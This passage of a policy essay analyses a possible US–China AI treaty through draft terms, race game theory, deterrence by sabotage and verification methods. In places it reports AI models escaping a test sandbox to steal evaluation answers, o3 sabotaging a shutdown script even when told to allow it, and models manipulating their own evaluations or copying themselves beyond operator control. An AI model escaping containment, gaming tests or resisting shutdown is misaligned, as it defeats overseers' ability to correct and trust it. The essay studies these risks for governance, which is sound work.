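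The draft therefore restricts research that would greatly improve general-purpose models or make them much cheaper to train. It also restricts work on training across scattered sites, more efficient AI chips and better chip manufacturing. The technical body would decide which of this research to forbid and which to allow under supervision. States would have to prevent anyone from funding, teaching, publishing or carrying out forbidden research. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain unrestricted.

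The restrictions on research are probably the hardest part of the draft for either country to accept, since a university lecture could put a state in breach. Scher and colleagues say they dislike such restrictions but see no alternative, because developers can improve models through better methods as well as more compute.

Other states would join mainly to get chips. Members could buy AI chips from one another with a presumption of approval, while sellers would normally have to refuse non-members. Chipmaking machines would be harder to get, even for members, because a country might join, build a chip industry and then leave. Non-members could still rent computing time in monitored data centres. Taiwan, where most AI chips come from, could take part without signing, much as it accepts nuclear inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

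In return for the chips, new members would accept rules that only the Council could change. They could recommend amendments, but any the Council adopted would take effect for everyone. India or the European Union would probably object, although the draft allows the Council to add members.

The draft's main weakness is its treatment of existing models, because it restricts training much more tightly than inference, the running of a finished model. Scher and colleagues chose this approach because it was not clear, as of August 2025, that existing models could do much to advance superintelligence. They warned that once models could substantially automate AI research, a treaty would have to control inference too, which is harder to monitor. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since called for "pacing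 the frontier", partly because AI is speeding up its own development. The draft would still forbid the research, but the models able to do it would be running lawfully on monitored chips.

Scher and colleagues also outline a gradual route to their agreement. It would begin with a joint declaration that neither country will be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals. The two governments would then exchange confidential descriptions of their most consequential AI systems each year and announce very large training runs in advance. Training limits would come only after that. The early steps resemble what the two governments began in September, although announcing a training run would reveal a company's commercial plans to its competitors.

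### Other places to draw the line

*A Narrow Path*, which the campaign group ControlAI published in 2024, has a similar aim. It proposes a twenty-year moratorium on the most powerful models. It would also ban AI systems that improve other AI systems or can escape the computers their operators confine them to. Developers would have to show that a model stays within known bounds, and those working above a certain scale would need a licence.

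Most of these rules limit what a system can do, while Scher and colleagues mainly limit the resources used to build it. Rules about behaviour address the danger more directly, but they are harder to apply. Nearly every developer now uses AI to write some of its code, so a ban on AI that improves AI could cover almost nothing or almost the whole industry, depending on what counts as improving. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but they settled on compute because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

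Wagman, who once led Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, would let development continue until agreed warning signs appeared. Her examples include:

- rapid growth in the share of AI research that AI does by itself
- increasingly sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their own evaluations
- sharp progress towards dangerous biological or cyber capabilities
- unusual increases in the use of compute
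- development practices that make it much harder for people to see what a system is doing

If the signs showed that a dangerous capability was approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, specified kinds of work would slow down or stop. Governments may accept this more readily than a fixed ceiling, because it would restrict nothing until those signs appeared. But the two governments would have to agree in advance on numbers for "rapid", "sharp" and "unusual", or else argue about them when one side had the most to lose by stopping. Wagman's plan also depends on each government knowing what is going on inside the other's laboratories.

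Triolo's and McGuire's agendas are much narrower. Triolo's red lines would forbid certain uses of AI but would not restrict training. McGuire wants to confine talks to safety and says that Trump's goal in Beijing should not have been an agreement on AI safety. He thinks Washington should first widen its lead, because China will not accept meaningful constraints while it believes it can catch up. MacCarthy and Schonander present him as wanting the dialogue to aim for limits on development, but his own essay treats those limits as a more distant goal.

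The two agendas would not restrict most companies' work. If Triolo's red lines covered an attack on a power grid, a state would violate them by carrying out the attack, but a laboratory could train a model capable of it without violating them. The draft by Scher and colleagues would stop the laboratory much earlier, along with many others whose work was not meant for such attacks.

### Three hard cases

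Bessent said the talks aimed to make sure that "nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models", Semafor reported. Taken literally, that aim would end the commercial AI industry, since banks and Anthropic itself are non-state actors. A treaty would need a narrower phrase, and the recent history of Anthropic's Mythos model shows how hard it is to find one.

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software flaws and that the company would not release it publicly. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had found flaws that experts had missed for decades, and expected Chinese models to catch up soon. Anthropic shared Mythos with selected organisations so that they could repair their systems. By July it had shared the model with 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese. In June Anthropic released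 Fable 5, a version with safeguards that blocked sensitive questions about biology and cybersecurity. Three days later the US government restricted foreign access to both models, and Anthropic withdrew Fable 5. By mid-July the government had lifted the controls on Fable 5, but only approved American users could use the more capable Mythos 5.

A ban on "AI cyberweapons" would not settle whether Anthropic had done anything wrong, because the skill that lets a model repair a bank's software also lets it break in. Whether the company had violated a ban on giving such models to "malicious" users would depend on what it knew about each user. A workable rule would probably base restrictions on access on test results. For example, if a model scored above an agreed mark at finding unknown software flaws, its developer could release it only to identified customers, unless it had safeguards that passed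 a second test.

Such a rule would have allowed the release of Fable 5, but it would have stopped any developer from publishing the weights of an equally capable model, since users could remove the safeguards. The burden would fall mainly on Chinese companies, so Beijing would probably object. The rule would also go against American policy, since the Trump administration's action plan of July 2025 encouraged open models and described them as having "geostrategic value".

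In the next case, a military AI system analyzes drone footage and recommends targets, and an officer approves each strike. Bessent's wording would permit this, but it leaves out the facts that determine whether the officer has control. An officer who has five minutes to decide, sees the original footage and has rejected one recommendation in six probably has control, while one who sees only a map reference and a confidence score and has never rejected a recommendation probably doesn't.

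The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania finds such terms vague, and warns that AI systems reacting to one another could escalate a conflict rapidly even under human oversight. Rajan and Badman (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, propose a more specific category, autonomous weapons that use AI for targeting or battlefield decisions. A treaty that borrowed this definition would still need to specify whether it covers systems that only give advice. The Belfer Center describes the legal rules for such decision-support systems as unfinished.

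Negotiators could write a stricter rule that requires a named officer to spend a minimum time examining the evidence for each target and to record every approval and refusal. Both armies would dislike this rule because they want AI largely for its speed. It would also miss the earlier stages at which AI shapes a decision. Qi Haotian, in the Tsinghua collection, notes that AI is "embedded" at many points in large systems of people and machines. If software has already chosen which footage the officer sees, even an officer who reviews it carefully has less control than someone reading the record would think.

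In the last case, a cloud company leases half of a data centre to an army. If the treaty applied only to "military AI", it could cover the leased chips only while the lease lasted. If it exempted the armed forces, a government could hide a forbidden training run by having its army lease the chips. The draft by Scher and colleagues mostly avoids the problem because it covers any cluster above the threshold, whoever owns or uses it.

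The draft leaves a loophole because it allows foreign inspectors less physical access to sites that matter to national security. An army could therefore lease a site to keep inspectors out. Owners must give 14 days' notice before they move chips, but this rule would not cover a lease that leaves the chips in place. A further clause could require notice of a new tenant, or keep the inspection rules the same when the tenant changes.

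The army could also use its half of the building to run an existing model that picks targets. The draft would not stop it, since targeting advice is neither training nor AI research. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, warns that the open release of very capable general-purpose models could affect how countries compete in military technology. An army that downloads such a model is using the same model that a school or a shop might use. Because a treaty cannot rely on a line between civilian and military models, a limit on training has to apply to chips and a rule on human control has to apply to strikes.

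### Wording that a state can break

In 2015 the United States and China agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the cyber-theft of trade secrets "with the intent of providing competitive advantages" to its companies. Kimmel calls the agreement short-lived and unenforceable, because neither side trusted the other to judge intent. A government could steal a design, pass it to a manufacturer and claim that it had been gathering intelligence for defence.

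Scher and colleagues face the same difficulty with superintelligence, which they define as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that capability. Their draft therefore presumes that a developer who trains a model beyond the limits without authorisation is aiming for superintelligence. A prosecutor would need to prove only the number of operations used in training, whatever the developer intended.

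Several of the other duties could be nearly as exact. A ban on letting a machine order a nuclear launch is clear, although it covers only the final decision. A notice clause could list events, such as a model copying itself to a computer outside its operator's control, and require each government to notify the other within 24 hours of discovering one. A testing clause could name the tests, the pass mark and the number of days before release. "Dangerous capability", "meaningful human control" and research that "significantly" improves a model are much harder to define, because each requires a judgement that the two governments would make differently.

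Diplomats often settle such disagreements with softer language, replacing "report within 24 hours" with "share information on serious incidents as appropriate". This is easier to sign and may still encourage officials to talk. But if China said nothing for a month about a model that had escaped human control, the United States could not show that China had broken the agreement. American companies could then argue that they should not have to report either. Neither side has much reason to accept burdensome obligations when it cannot tell whether the other is complying.

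A soft limit on development could do harm. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* argues that an ineffective pause might use up the political will for a better one and waste the leading country's head start. Chips could also pile up while training was paused, which would make the next advance faster and more dangerous. The essay still concludes that a simple slowdown is probably better than none.

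Exact wording also carries a risk. R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* advises Washington to talk but sign nothing, arguing that binding limits favour a side that breaks them over one that honours them. The objection is strongest where a clause is clear but cheating is hard to detect. An American company that broke a clear limit would risk a lawsuit or a leak to the press, while a secret Chinese project might face neither. The objection is much weaker against a duty to report incidents, because a government that complied would give away some information but none of its capability.

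Numerical limits also go out of date. After a few years of better methods, a ceiling that once held back the most capable models may allow models just as powerful. The governments could write the figure into the treaty and renegotiate it as the technology changes, or let a technical body adjust it, as Scher and colleagues propose. Letting a technical body adjust it would commit each government to limits it could not know in advance. The draft's veto would protect both governments from unwelcome changes, but either could also use it to block a stricter limit after the old one had stopped working.

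Most of the duties that are easiest to state exactly would demand little of either country. The United States and China could ban nuclear launches ordered by machines and require prompt notice of incidents listed in the treaty without slowing any company's work. A ceiling on training compute can be stated just as exactly, but it would slow every leading developer in both countries.

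## Whether both sides would gain from restraint

A limit that slows every leading developer would require both governments to give up something they value, so each would need a reason to want it. The usual argument is that AI nobody can control endangers both countries, whichever of them builds it, and that each government would rather both sides held back than both raced. If so, a deal that assures each government of the other's restraint should leave both better off.

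### How far the danger is shared

An AI system that escapes control is clearly a danger to both countries. In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models stole the answers to a cybersecurity test that OpenAI was giving them (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). If the answers had been on a server in Shanghai, the models would presumably have broken into that one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worries that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

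Other harms stay largely within one country. If AI puts millions of Americans out of work or helps the Chinese police watch dissidents, the other government has little direct stake. The argument for a treaty is therefore much stronger for escaped systems and engineered diseases than for irresponsible AI in general.

Some researchers think even the shared danger is exaggerated. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) collects their replies to a report on self-improving AI that Anthropic published in June. The AI specialist Gary Marcus said the report's evidence showed faster programming tools under human supervision, which are far from machines that improve themselves. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said physical limits would slow any such process. Both men spoke before the Hugging Face breach, which required no self-improvement.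 Their objections also concern how likely a catastrophe is and have little bearing on who would suffer from it.

Whether each side prefers joint restraint to a joint race depends partly on what it would lose by holding back. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, so a delay could mean more deaths in both countries. He still thinks an extra year or two of safety work would be worthwhile before models reach critical levels of capability. A government that expected to win the race might disagree, because it would compare restraint with victory rather than with a tie.

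### The race as a game

Suppose each government either holds back or races. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3, and if both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. The table lists the American payoff first.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **United States races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a prisoner's dilemma, the United States and China would both gain from mutual restraint, but each does better by racing whatever the other does. If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 3 by holding back and 4 by racing. If China races, the United States gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. China faces the same payoffs, so both countries race and get 1 when they could have had 3. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) used this model to describe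 the companies' position. Assuring each side of the other's restraint does not solve the problem, because a government certain that its rival will hold back still does better by racing.

The risk of disaster changes this. Suppose that if one or both countries race, there is a probability *d* of a catastrophe that leaves both with 0. Racing alone then yields 4(1 − *d*) on average, which is less than 3 when *d* is above 0.25. Above that threshold, a government that is sure its rival will hold back does better to hold back too. But if the rival races, racing yields 1 − *d* on average and holding back yields 0, so racing is still the better choice. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both stable, and the outcome depends on what each country expects the other to do.

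Game theorists call this an assurance game, or stag hunt. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that a race to superintelligence is such a "trust dilemma". A state would race because it expected superintelligence to bring decisive military power, but the same expectation gives its rival a reason to attack first and both states a reason to neglect safety.

In practice, neither government can be sure that the other will comply. Let *q* be the probability that the rival signs the treaty and then secretly races, and *d* the probability that racing causes a disaster. Holding back has an expected value of 3(1 − *q*). Racing yields 4 if the rival complies, 1 if it secretly races, and 0 if there is a disaster, so its expected value is (1 − *d*)(4 − 3*q*). Holding back is better when *q* is less than (4*d* − 1)/(3*d*).

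| Probability of disaster if anyone races (*d*) | Highest chance of secret racing at which restraint still pays (*q*) |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.22 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 0.75 | 0.89 |

A government that thinks a race has a 50% chance of ending in disaster should keep a treaty even if it suspects that its rival is probably cheating. One that puts the chance at 30% needs to be at least 78% confident that its rival is honest. Inspections could provide some of that confidence by lowering *q*, but they would not sway a government that saw little danger in racing. If Washington put *d* at 0.1, its payoff from racing alone would be 3.6, so it would race even against a rival it trusted completely, and one such government is enough to defeat a treaty.

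### What the game leaves out

The table assigns a value of 0 to both a rival's victory and a catastrophe. Many American strategists would rate a rival's victory lower. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares a country three years behind in AI to an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. If a rival's victory is worth −2, the tolerable chance of cheating at *d* = 0.5 falls from 0.67 to 0.4.

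The rival's victory could also be much less serious than that. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks which capabilities a country would lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a small advantage in models would lead to military domination. Factories, energy, minerals and alliances matter too. If second place were worth 1, the same as when both countries race, a country would lose nothing by holding back while its rival raced. The claim that AI would bring great military power therefore makes people want to win and also makes them less willing to trust a treaty, but there is little evidence about how large that power would be.

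The game also assumes that two racers are no more dangerous than one. If each independently had a 30% chance of causing a disaster, a joint race would have a 51% chance, and the tolerable level of cheating would rise from 0.22 to 0.29. Real governments can choose how fast to go, and they choose repeatedly. A country that discovered cheating after three months could start racing again, having lost three months rather than the whole race, unless progress was by then so fast that three months decided the outcome. The companies that build the systems may also want to race when their government does not, or the reverse.

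*Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2013), models how much safety developers choose during a race, rather than whether they race or hold back. Each team has a level of skill and picks a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner avoids disaster with a probability equal to its level of safety. The model also includes enmity, which measures how much each team minds losing. At 0 a team does not care who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's victory is as bad as disaster.

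If the teams know each other's skill, the leader chooses a level of safety equal to its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If it were any more cautious, the second team could overtake it by cutting its own precautions. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. Even without a treaty, halving the enmity would double the safety to 0.6 and cut the chance of disaster to 40%.

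"Racing to the Precipice", by Stuart Armstrong and his co-authors, found that extra teams and extra enmity can both increase the danger. More surprisingly, information about who is ahead can also increase it, because a team that knows the race is close has a reason to cut corners on safety. Evidence that a rival is keeping its promises should reassure a government. But officials in the AI dialogue might also compare what their models can do, and a government may not be reassured to learn that its rival has nearly caught up.

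Later work found that the length of the race also matters. In *To Regulate or Not* (2020), The Anh Han and colleagues modelled a population of developers that copy whichever strategy is doing best. When a developer could win quickly, those who ignored safety won, and society was worse off. But private and common interests conflicted only for some combinations of risk and timing. In a long race with a low risk of disaster, safety rules could make everyone worse off by slowing useful work. If the race can be won within a few years, as many developers now believe, the case for a common limit is stronger than it was when people expected the race to last decades.

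### Gains measured against a rival

These payoffs measure only what a country gets for itself. Governments also care about relative gains, meaning what they gain compared with a rival, because the rival may later use its wealth or power against them. Suppose each government subtracts half of the other's payoff from its own. Joint restraint is then worth 1.5 instead of 3, while racing alone is still worth 4 because the loser's payoff is 0. The probability of disaster would have to exceed 0.625, rather than 0.25, for restraint to be the best reply to restraint. If each government subtracted all of the other's payoff, joint restraint would be worth 0 and no probability below 1 would be high enough.

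Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, think that relative gains govern Chinese policy. They expect Beijing to join an agreement only if its leaders believe it would give China a comparative advantage. They think China wants AI arms control because it is behind and would benefit from slowing everyone else while it sped up. They also expect China to cheat, because only American companies would have to fear the courts. They cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet record on arms control as precedents. In terms of the game, they put *q* close to 1.

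No government cares only about its relative position. One that did would see a catastrophe that ruined both sides as leaving it no worse off than its rival. The United States and China have also traded with each other for decades, to the benefit of both. Concern about relative gains still makes a deal harder. The political scientist Duncan Snidal showed in 1991 that this effect is strongest with two states and weakens as others join, because a state that falls slightly behind one partner may gain on the rest.

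A country that expects to lose an open race has more to gain from mutual restraint than the leader has, and it would lose that benefit if the leader caught it cheating and began racing again, so being behind is not by itself a reason to cheat. Dodge and Hochberg's argument holds only if China could cheat undetected for long enough to overtake the United States. They also report that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 test runs, and in 7 of 100 when testers told it to allow the shutdown, and they call it "incredibly important" to control the spread of such capabilities. Yet they recommend that the United States go "as quickly as possible" and deny China the means to keep up, which makes sense only if faster American development adds little to the danger.

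### What each government believes

Trump's public remarks imply that he thinks the risk is very low. When reporters in Ireland asked him on 13 September whether the industry should slow down, he said that the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI wins". He blamed "negative forces" for raising fears of "things that won't happen", and suggested that winning would itself help with the risks (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). If he is right that winning would help, the leader reduces *d* by racing, and the case for mutual restraint fails.

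The Trump administration's conduct has been less consistent. In June it issued an executive order acknowledging the national security risks of frontier models, then restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models. By November Trump accepted "minimum guardrails" but still opposed strong regulation. These steps fit a government that fears misuse of American models by rivals and criminals much more than it fears losing control of them. Such a government would want a treaty that limited the spread of dangerous models but not one that slowed its own laboratories.

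Chinese leaders speak about loss of control more readily. Xi said in Shenzhen that AI should always remain under human control, and the second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which official standards bodies released in September 2025, lists loss of human control among the risks. But in its recommendations for the 2026–2030 five-year plan, the Communist Party also calls on the country to seize the "commanding heights" of AI's industrial uses, and in the next sentence it calls for stronger laws and ethical rules. The Party presents speed and safety as compatible aims and does not suggest trading one for the other.

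The best test so far of whether China wants the United States to slow down came in September, when American companies themselves proposed doing so. According to Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, China's Foreign Ministry dismissed Amodei's essay as "fearmongering", and the Global Times, a state-backed tabloid, called it a "Cold War playbook". If Beijing had simply wanted American companies to stop, it would have kept quiet or welcomed the proposal.

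However, the same essay also asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to ...", as Stan (2026) notes in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. China was rejecting a package in which Americans would slow down a little and Chinese companies would lose access to chips, so its response was not a clean test of whether it would accept a slowdown alone. Although the editorial alleged fearmongering, it also warned that shutting China out would increase the "risks of loss of control in global AI development", according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026).

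Chinese experts mostly distrust Anthropic's motives and doubt that voluntary restraint would work. The Fudan researchers point out that Anthropic filed for a stock market listing three days before its June report, when investors valued it at $965 billion, and that a pause would keep new competitors out. They add that the company has helped the National Security Agency design offensive cyber operations. They also say that no state is inclined to restrict its own capabilities voluntarily, which would apply to China as much as to the United States. Analysts in the Global Times article *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) also see such calls as an attempt to maintain market dominance.

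Dodge and Hochberg make nearly the same accusation against China. In each country, writers who distrust the other see its talk of safety as a way to hold back a competitor. Some of them may be right about the motive, but a limit that binds both sides can still be worthwhile when motives are mixed. Singer thinks Beijing is refusing more because of the present rivalry than because of a settled position, and that it could change its mind as Chinese companies find signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

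### Companies that asked to slow down

The companies have gone further than either government. In its June report, *When AI Builds Itself*, Anthropic said that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's own software, and warned that AI might be able to design its successors within two years. Anthropic said the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development. Under the conditions quoted in Goldstein (2026), *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, several well-resourced laboratories "in multiple countries" would have to stop on the same terms, and each would need to verify that the others had. Anthropic admitted that the incentive to defect was "enormous", because whoever carried on could inherit the lead. Goldstein observes that the report never mentioned China by name.

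OpenAI took a similar position soon afterwards. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wanted an international organisation that could slow frontier development when necessary. Neither company stopped work, and Anthropic released its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models five days after its report. The Fudan researchers took that release as a sign of how little leading companies want to slow down on their own.

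On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of the leading laboratories, including Amodei and Pachocki, published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. It did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, as saying "they don't want a pause", though they wanted to be able to have one later.

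On 6 September, Pachocki wrote that laboratories should voluntarily pace their work until the industry had safety standards, and that governments should prioritize coordinating on future development, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI chief scientist argues for AI research slowdown* (2026). Six days later, Amodei published an essay with a three-step plan. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and speed limits, with government help because competition law might forbid some of this coordination. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay within nine hours.

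Amodei attached the condition that pacing among democracies "will be limited by the lead that U.S. companies have" over China (quoted in Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). If they slowed by more than that lead, Chinese projects would pull ahead. This is the rule from *Racing to the Precipice* that the leader can put only as much effort into safety as its lead allows.

Amodei wants a year or two, but on public measures the American lead is between about three and seven months. Even if the true lead is somewhat longer, American companies probably cannot get that much time without either a wider lead or an agreement with China. He wants both. In a second essay in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes his third step as seeking coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". Tighter controls might lengthen the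 lead, but they also give Beijing more reason to suspect that the slowdown is aimed at China.

The companies may have more room to slow down than this suggests. Dodge and Hochberg say that DeepSeek almost certainly trained its models on the outputs of Western ones. To the extent that Chinese developers learn from American models, they would slow down when the Americans did, and they could not overtake them by copying alone.

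David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, replied to Amodei that slowing down would let adversaries catch up, and challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. So far the two companies have mostly agreed to outside monitoring. By November outside evaluators were working inside Anthropic, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence had recommended similar steps to the rest of the industry. Amodei described Anthropic's own measures as first steps and was still proposing a legal speed limit on self-improving AI, along with other rules. He called a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Leicht had said in September that the industry still needed to decide whether pacing meant limiting capabilities, computing power, or the share of computing power that goes to research. Until it decides, an American negotiator has no domestic standard to offer China.

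Although it expected no treaty, the Center for American Progress urged the two governments to discuss the pace of AI development in their September talks. The public results mention risks and incidents but not speed. The companies' statements nevertheless weaken the objection that only outsiders with nothing to lose want a slower race. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that, as OpenAI was describing how AI had accelerated its work, Pachocki said he hoped the industry would slow down. Such executives have commercial reasons to exaggerate the power of their products, but weaker ones to ask for a limit on them.

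### Deterrence in place of a treaty

The United States and China might restrain each other without signing anything. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then led the data company Scale AI, describe "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which a state that saw a rival making a bid for AI dominance would sabotage the project. It might start with spying and covert cyberattacks to spoil a training run, and could bomb the data centre as a last resort. Since each side knows this, neither has much reason to try for dominance. The paper argues that the AI powers are already in this position.

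The threat would change the payoffs even for a government that dismissed the risk of disaster. At *d* = 0.1, racing alone has a payoff of 3.6, which is higher than the payoff from restraint. If there is also a one in five chance that the rival will wreck the project and leave the racer with nothing, the payoff falls to 2.88 and restraint becomes the better choice. Deterrence therefore has an advantage over a treaty, because it requires Trump and Xi only to fear each other's reaction, not to agree about how dangerous AI is.

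Like a treaty, however, deterrence through the threat of sabotage depends on knowing what the rival is doing. A state would have to detect and sabotage a dangerous project before it succeeded, and without inspectors it would have to rely on spying. Nuclear deterrence is less demanding because a country can retaliate after an attack with its surviving missiles. If the decisive AI advance were a better method that ran on ordinary chips, there might be no single building to attack, and if the rival had already copied the model elsewhere, attacking the building would be useless.

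Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, questioned the comparison with nuclear weapons soon after the proposal appeared, and warned that a policy of preventive attack could make a crisis less stable. If Chinese hackers caused a fire at a data centre in Tennessee because they mistook the training of a customer service agent for a bid for superintelligence, the US government would have to decide whether to treat the fire as an act of war. An accident at a Chinese site the following week could then look like American retaliation.

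Hendrycks and his co-authors propose that states reduce such dangers by making clear which projects they would sabotage and how they would escalate, and by building data centres away from cities. The threat would work only if Washington and Beijing understood those thresholds in the same way. They would need to agree on what counts as a bid for dominance, how large a training run is too large and what evidence justifies an attack. The drafters of a treaty would have to answer much the same questions.

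## Whether compliance could be verified

Verification is how each party checks that the other is keeping an agreement. It raises three separate questions: whether a party can detect a breach, whether it can prove the breach to anyone else, and whether the inspected party can accept what inspectors would learn.

Suppose American analysts suspect that a plain building in Inner Mongolia holds a forbidden cluster of AI chips. An infrared satellite image might convince them but not the French or Indian governments, especially if Washington refused to reveal how good its satellites are. A visit could settle the matter, but if the building also housed military computers, Beijing would have a reason to refuse one even if it were not cheating.

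### Why states rarely agree to be watched

Rivals could save money by agreeing to end an arms race, but they seldom do. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that states avoid these agreements mainly because inspectors would learn more than whether a state is complying. Fear of cheating does not fully explain why agreements are rare, because a state can prove its honesty by letting inspectors in.

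In their model, one state may arm secretly while another watches. In each period, secret arming costs *k* and succeeds with probability λ, and monitoring detects an attempt with probability τ. If we ignore the discount on future payoffs, the first state keeps the agreement when

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

*S* is the most the other side can offer for compliance, and *G* is how much better off a cheater would be with the new weapon than under punishment. The left side is the expected loss from cheating, since the reward stops if the weapon appears or the monitor catches the attempt. A faster or more powerful weapon requires a higher τ. AI may be a hard case for both reasons if a lead of a few months could be decisive.

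In the model, a deal would always be possible if inspection revealed nothing except cheating, however strong the temptation to cheat. A state that saw its rival's first step immediately could respond as well as it could have without a deal, and both would have saved the cost of a race. Real inspections reveal more than cheating, so τ must be high enough to deter cheating but also stay below an upper limit. Past that limit, the watching state learns so much that it would do better to attack or outbuild its rival than to keep the agreement.

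Iraq could not find such a level. It had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, but it continued to obstruct inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security office that both concealed weapons work and protected him. He had reason to fear inspections, because the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to have him overthrown. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

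Between the world wars, the naval powers limited battleships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build in an open yard and spies could count the hulls. They failed to limit aircraft, because a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers and only intrusive inspections would have revealed the change. Britain resisted such inspections partly because they would have shown how low its stocks had fallen.

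A large data centre is hard to hide because it is huge and takes a long time to build. It is harder to verify what the centre is used for, because the same chips can train a forbidden model or run a bank's customer service chatbot.

### How far the nuclear comparison goes

The blog post *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes that the United States and China limit how many gigawatts of data centres they add, and verify compliance with methods from nuclear inspection. States would declare their largest data centres, as they declare nuclear sites to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Inspectors would account for chips as the agency accounts for uranium and plutonium, and could demand visits at short notice. The post reasonably argues that gigawatt data centres are easier to find than enrichment plants, because satellites can detect the sites and their heat.

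It is less clear that states could tolerate inspections inside the buildings. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares 24 technologies by how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses and by how widely armies and economies rely on them. Military and civilian uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, because one plant can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs. But nuclear technology is also isolated from the rest of the military and economy, so an inspector learns little about a country's tanks or its other industries. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal reactor technology, but they also saw that inspections would show Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb, which would give the Soviets less reason to attack.

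Military AI is hard to distinguish from civilian AI, and the technology is spreading through both armies and economies. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone" for arms control, and found that states almost never reached agreements on technologies in it, such as cyber weapons and modern drones. They expect the same of military AI, whose purpose is hidden in its code. Their argument applies less strongly to limits on very large training runs, because inspectors can count chips and measure electricity use without reading code.

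A forbidden AI model is also harder to recover than diverted uranium. Enough uranium for one bomb can make only one bomb, and inspectors may still find the material years later. But once a country has trained a model, it can copy it in hours, so inspectors who arrive a month late may find an empty cluster and have no way to retrieve the copies.

### The methods and how ready they are

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four checks. Inspectors must establish that there are no hidden computing clusters, that declared clusters do no undeclared work, that the declared work happened as described, and that it obeyed the rules. A government that wants to cheat has to defeat only one check, so the weakest one largely determines the strength of the system.

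Two other studies estimate when the verification tools could be ready. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) assumes that the cheating party is a government willing to spend billions of dollars on evasion. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty hardware-based mechanisms and finds that those a treaty would need most are the least mature.

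| Method | What it can show | Readiness | Time needed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Who owns each chip and where it should be | High | Under 1 year | Scher and Thiergart |
| Inspections of declared sites | How many chips are present and whether any leave | High | Under 1 year to count chips, under 2 to monitor the gates | Scher and Thiergart |
| Chips that report their location | Roughly where a chip is | High, but current chips may not be secure enough | 2–4 years | Scher and Thiergart |
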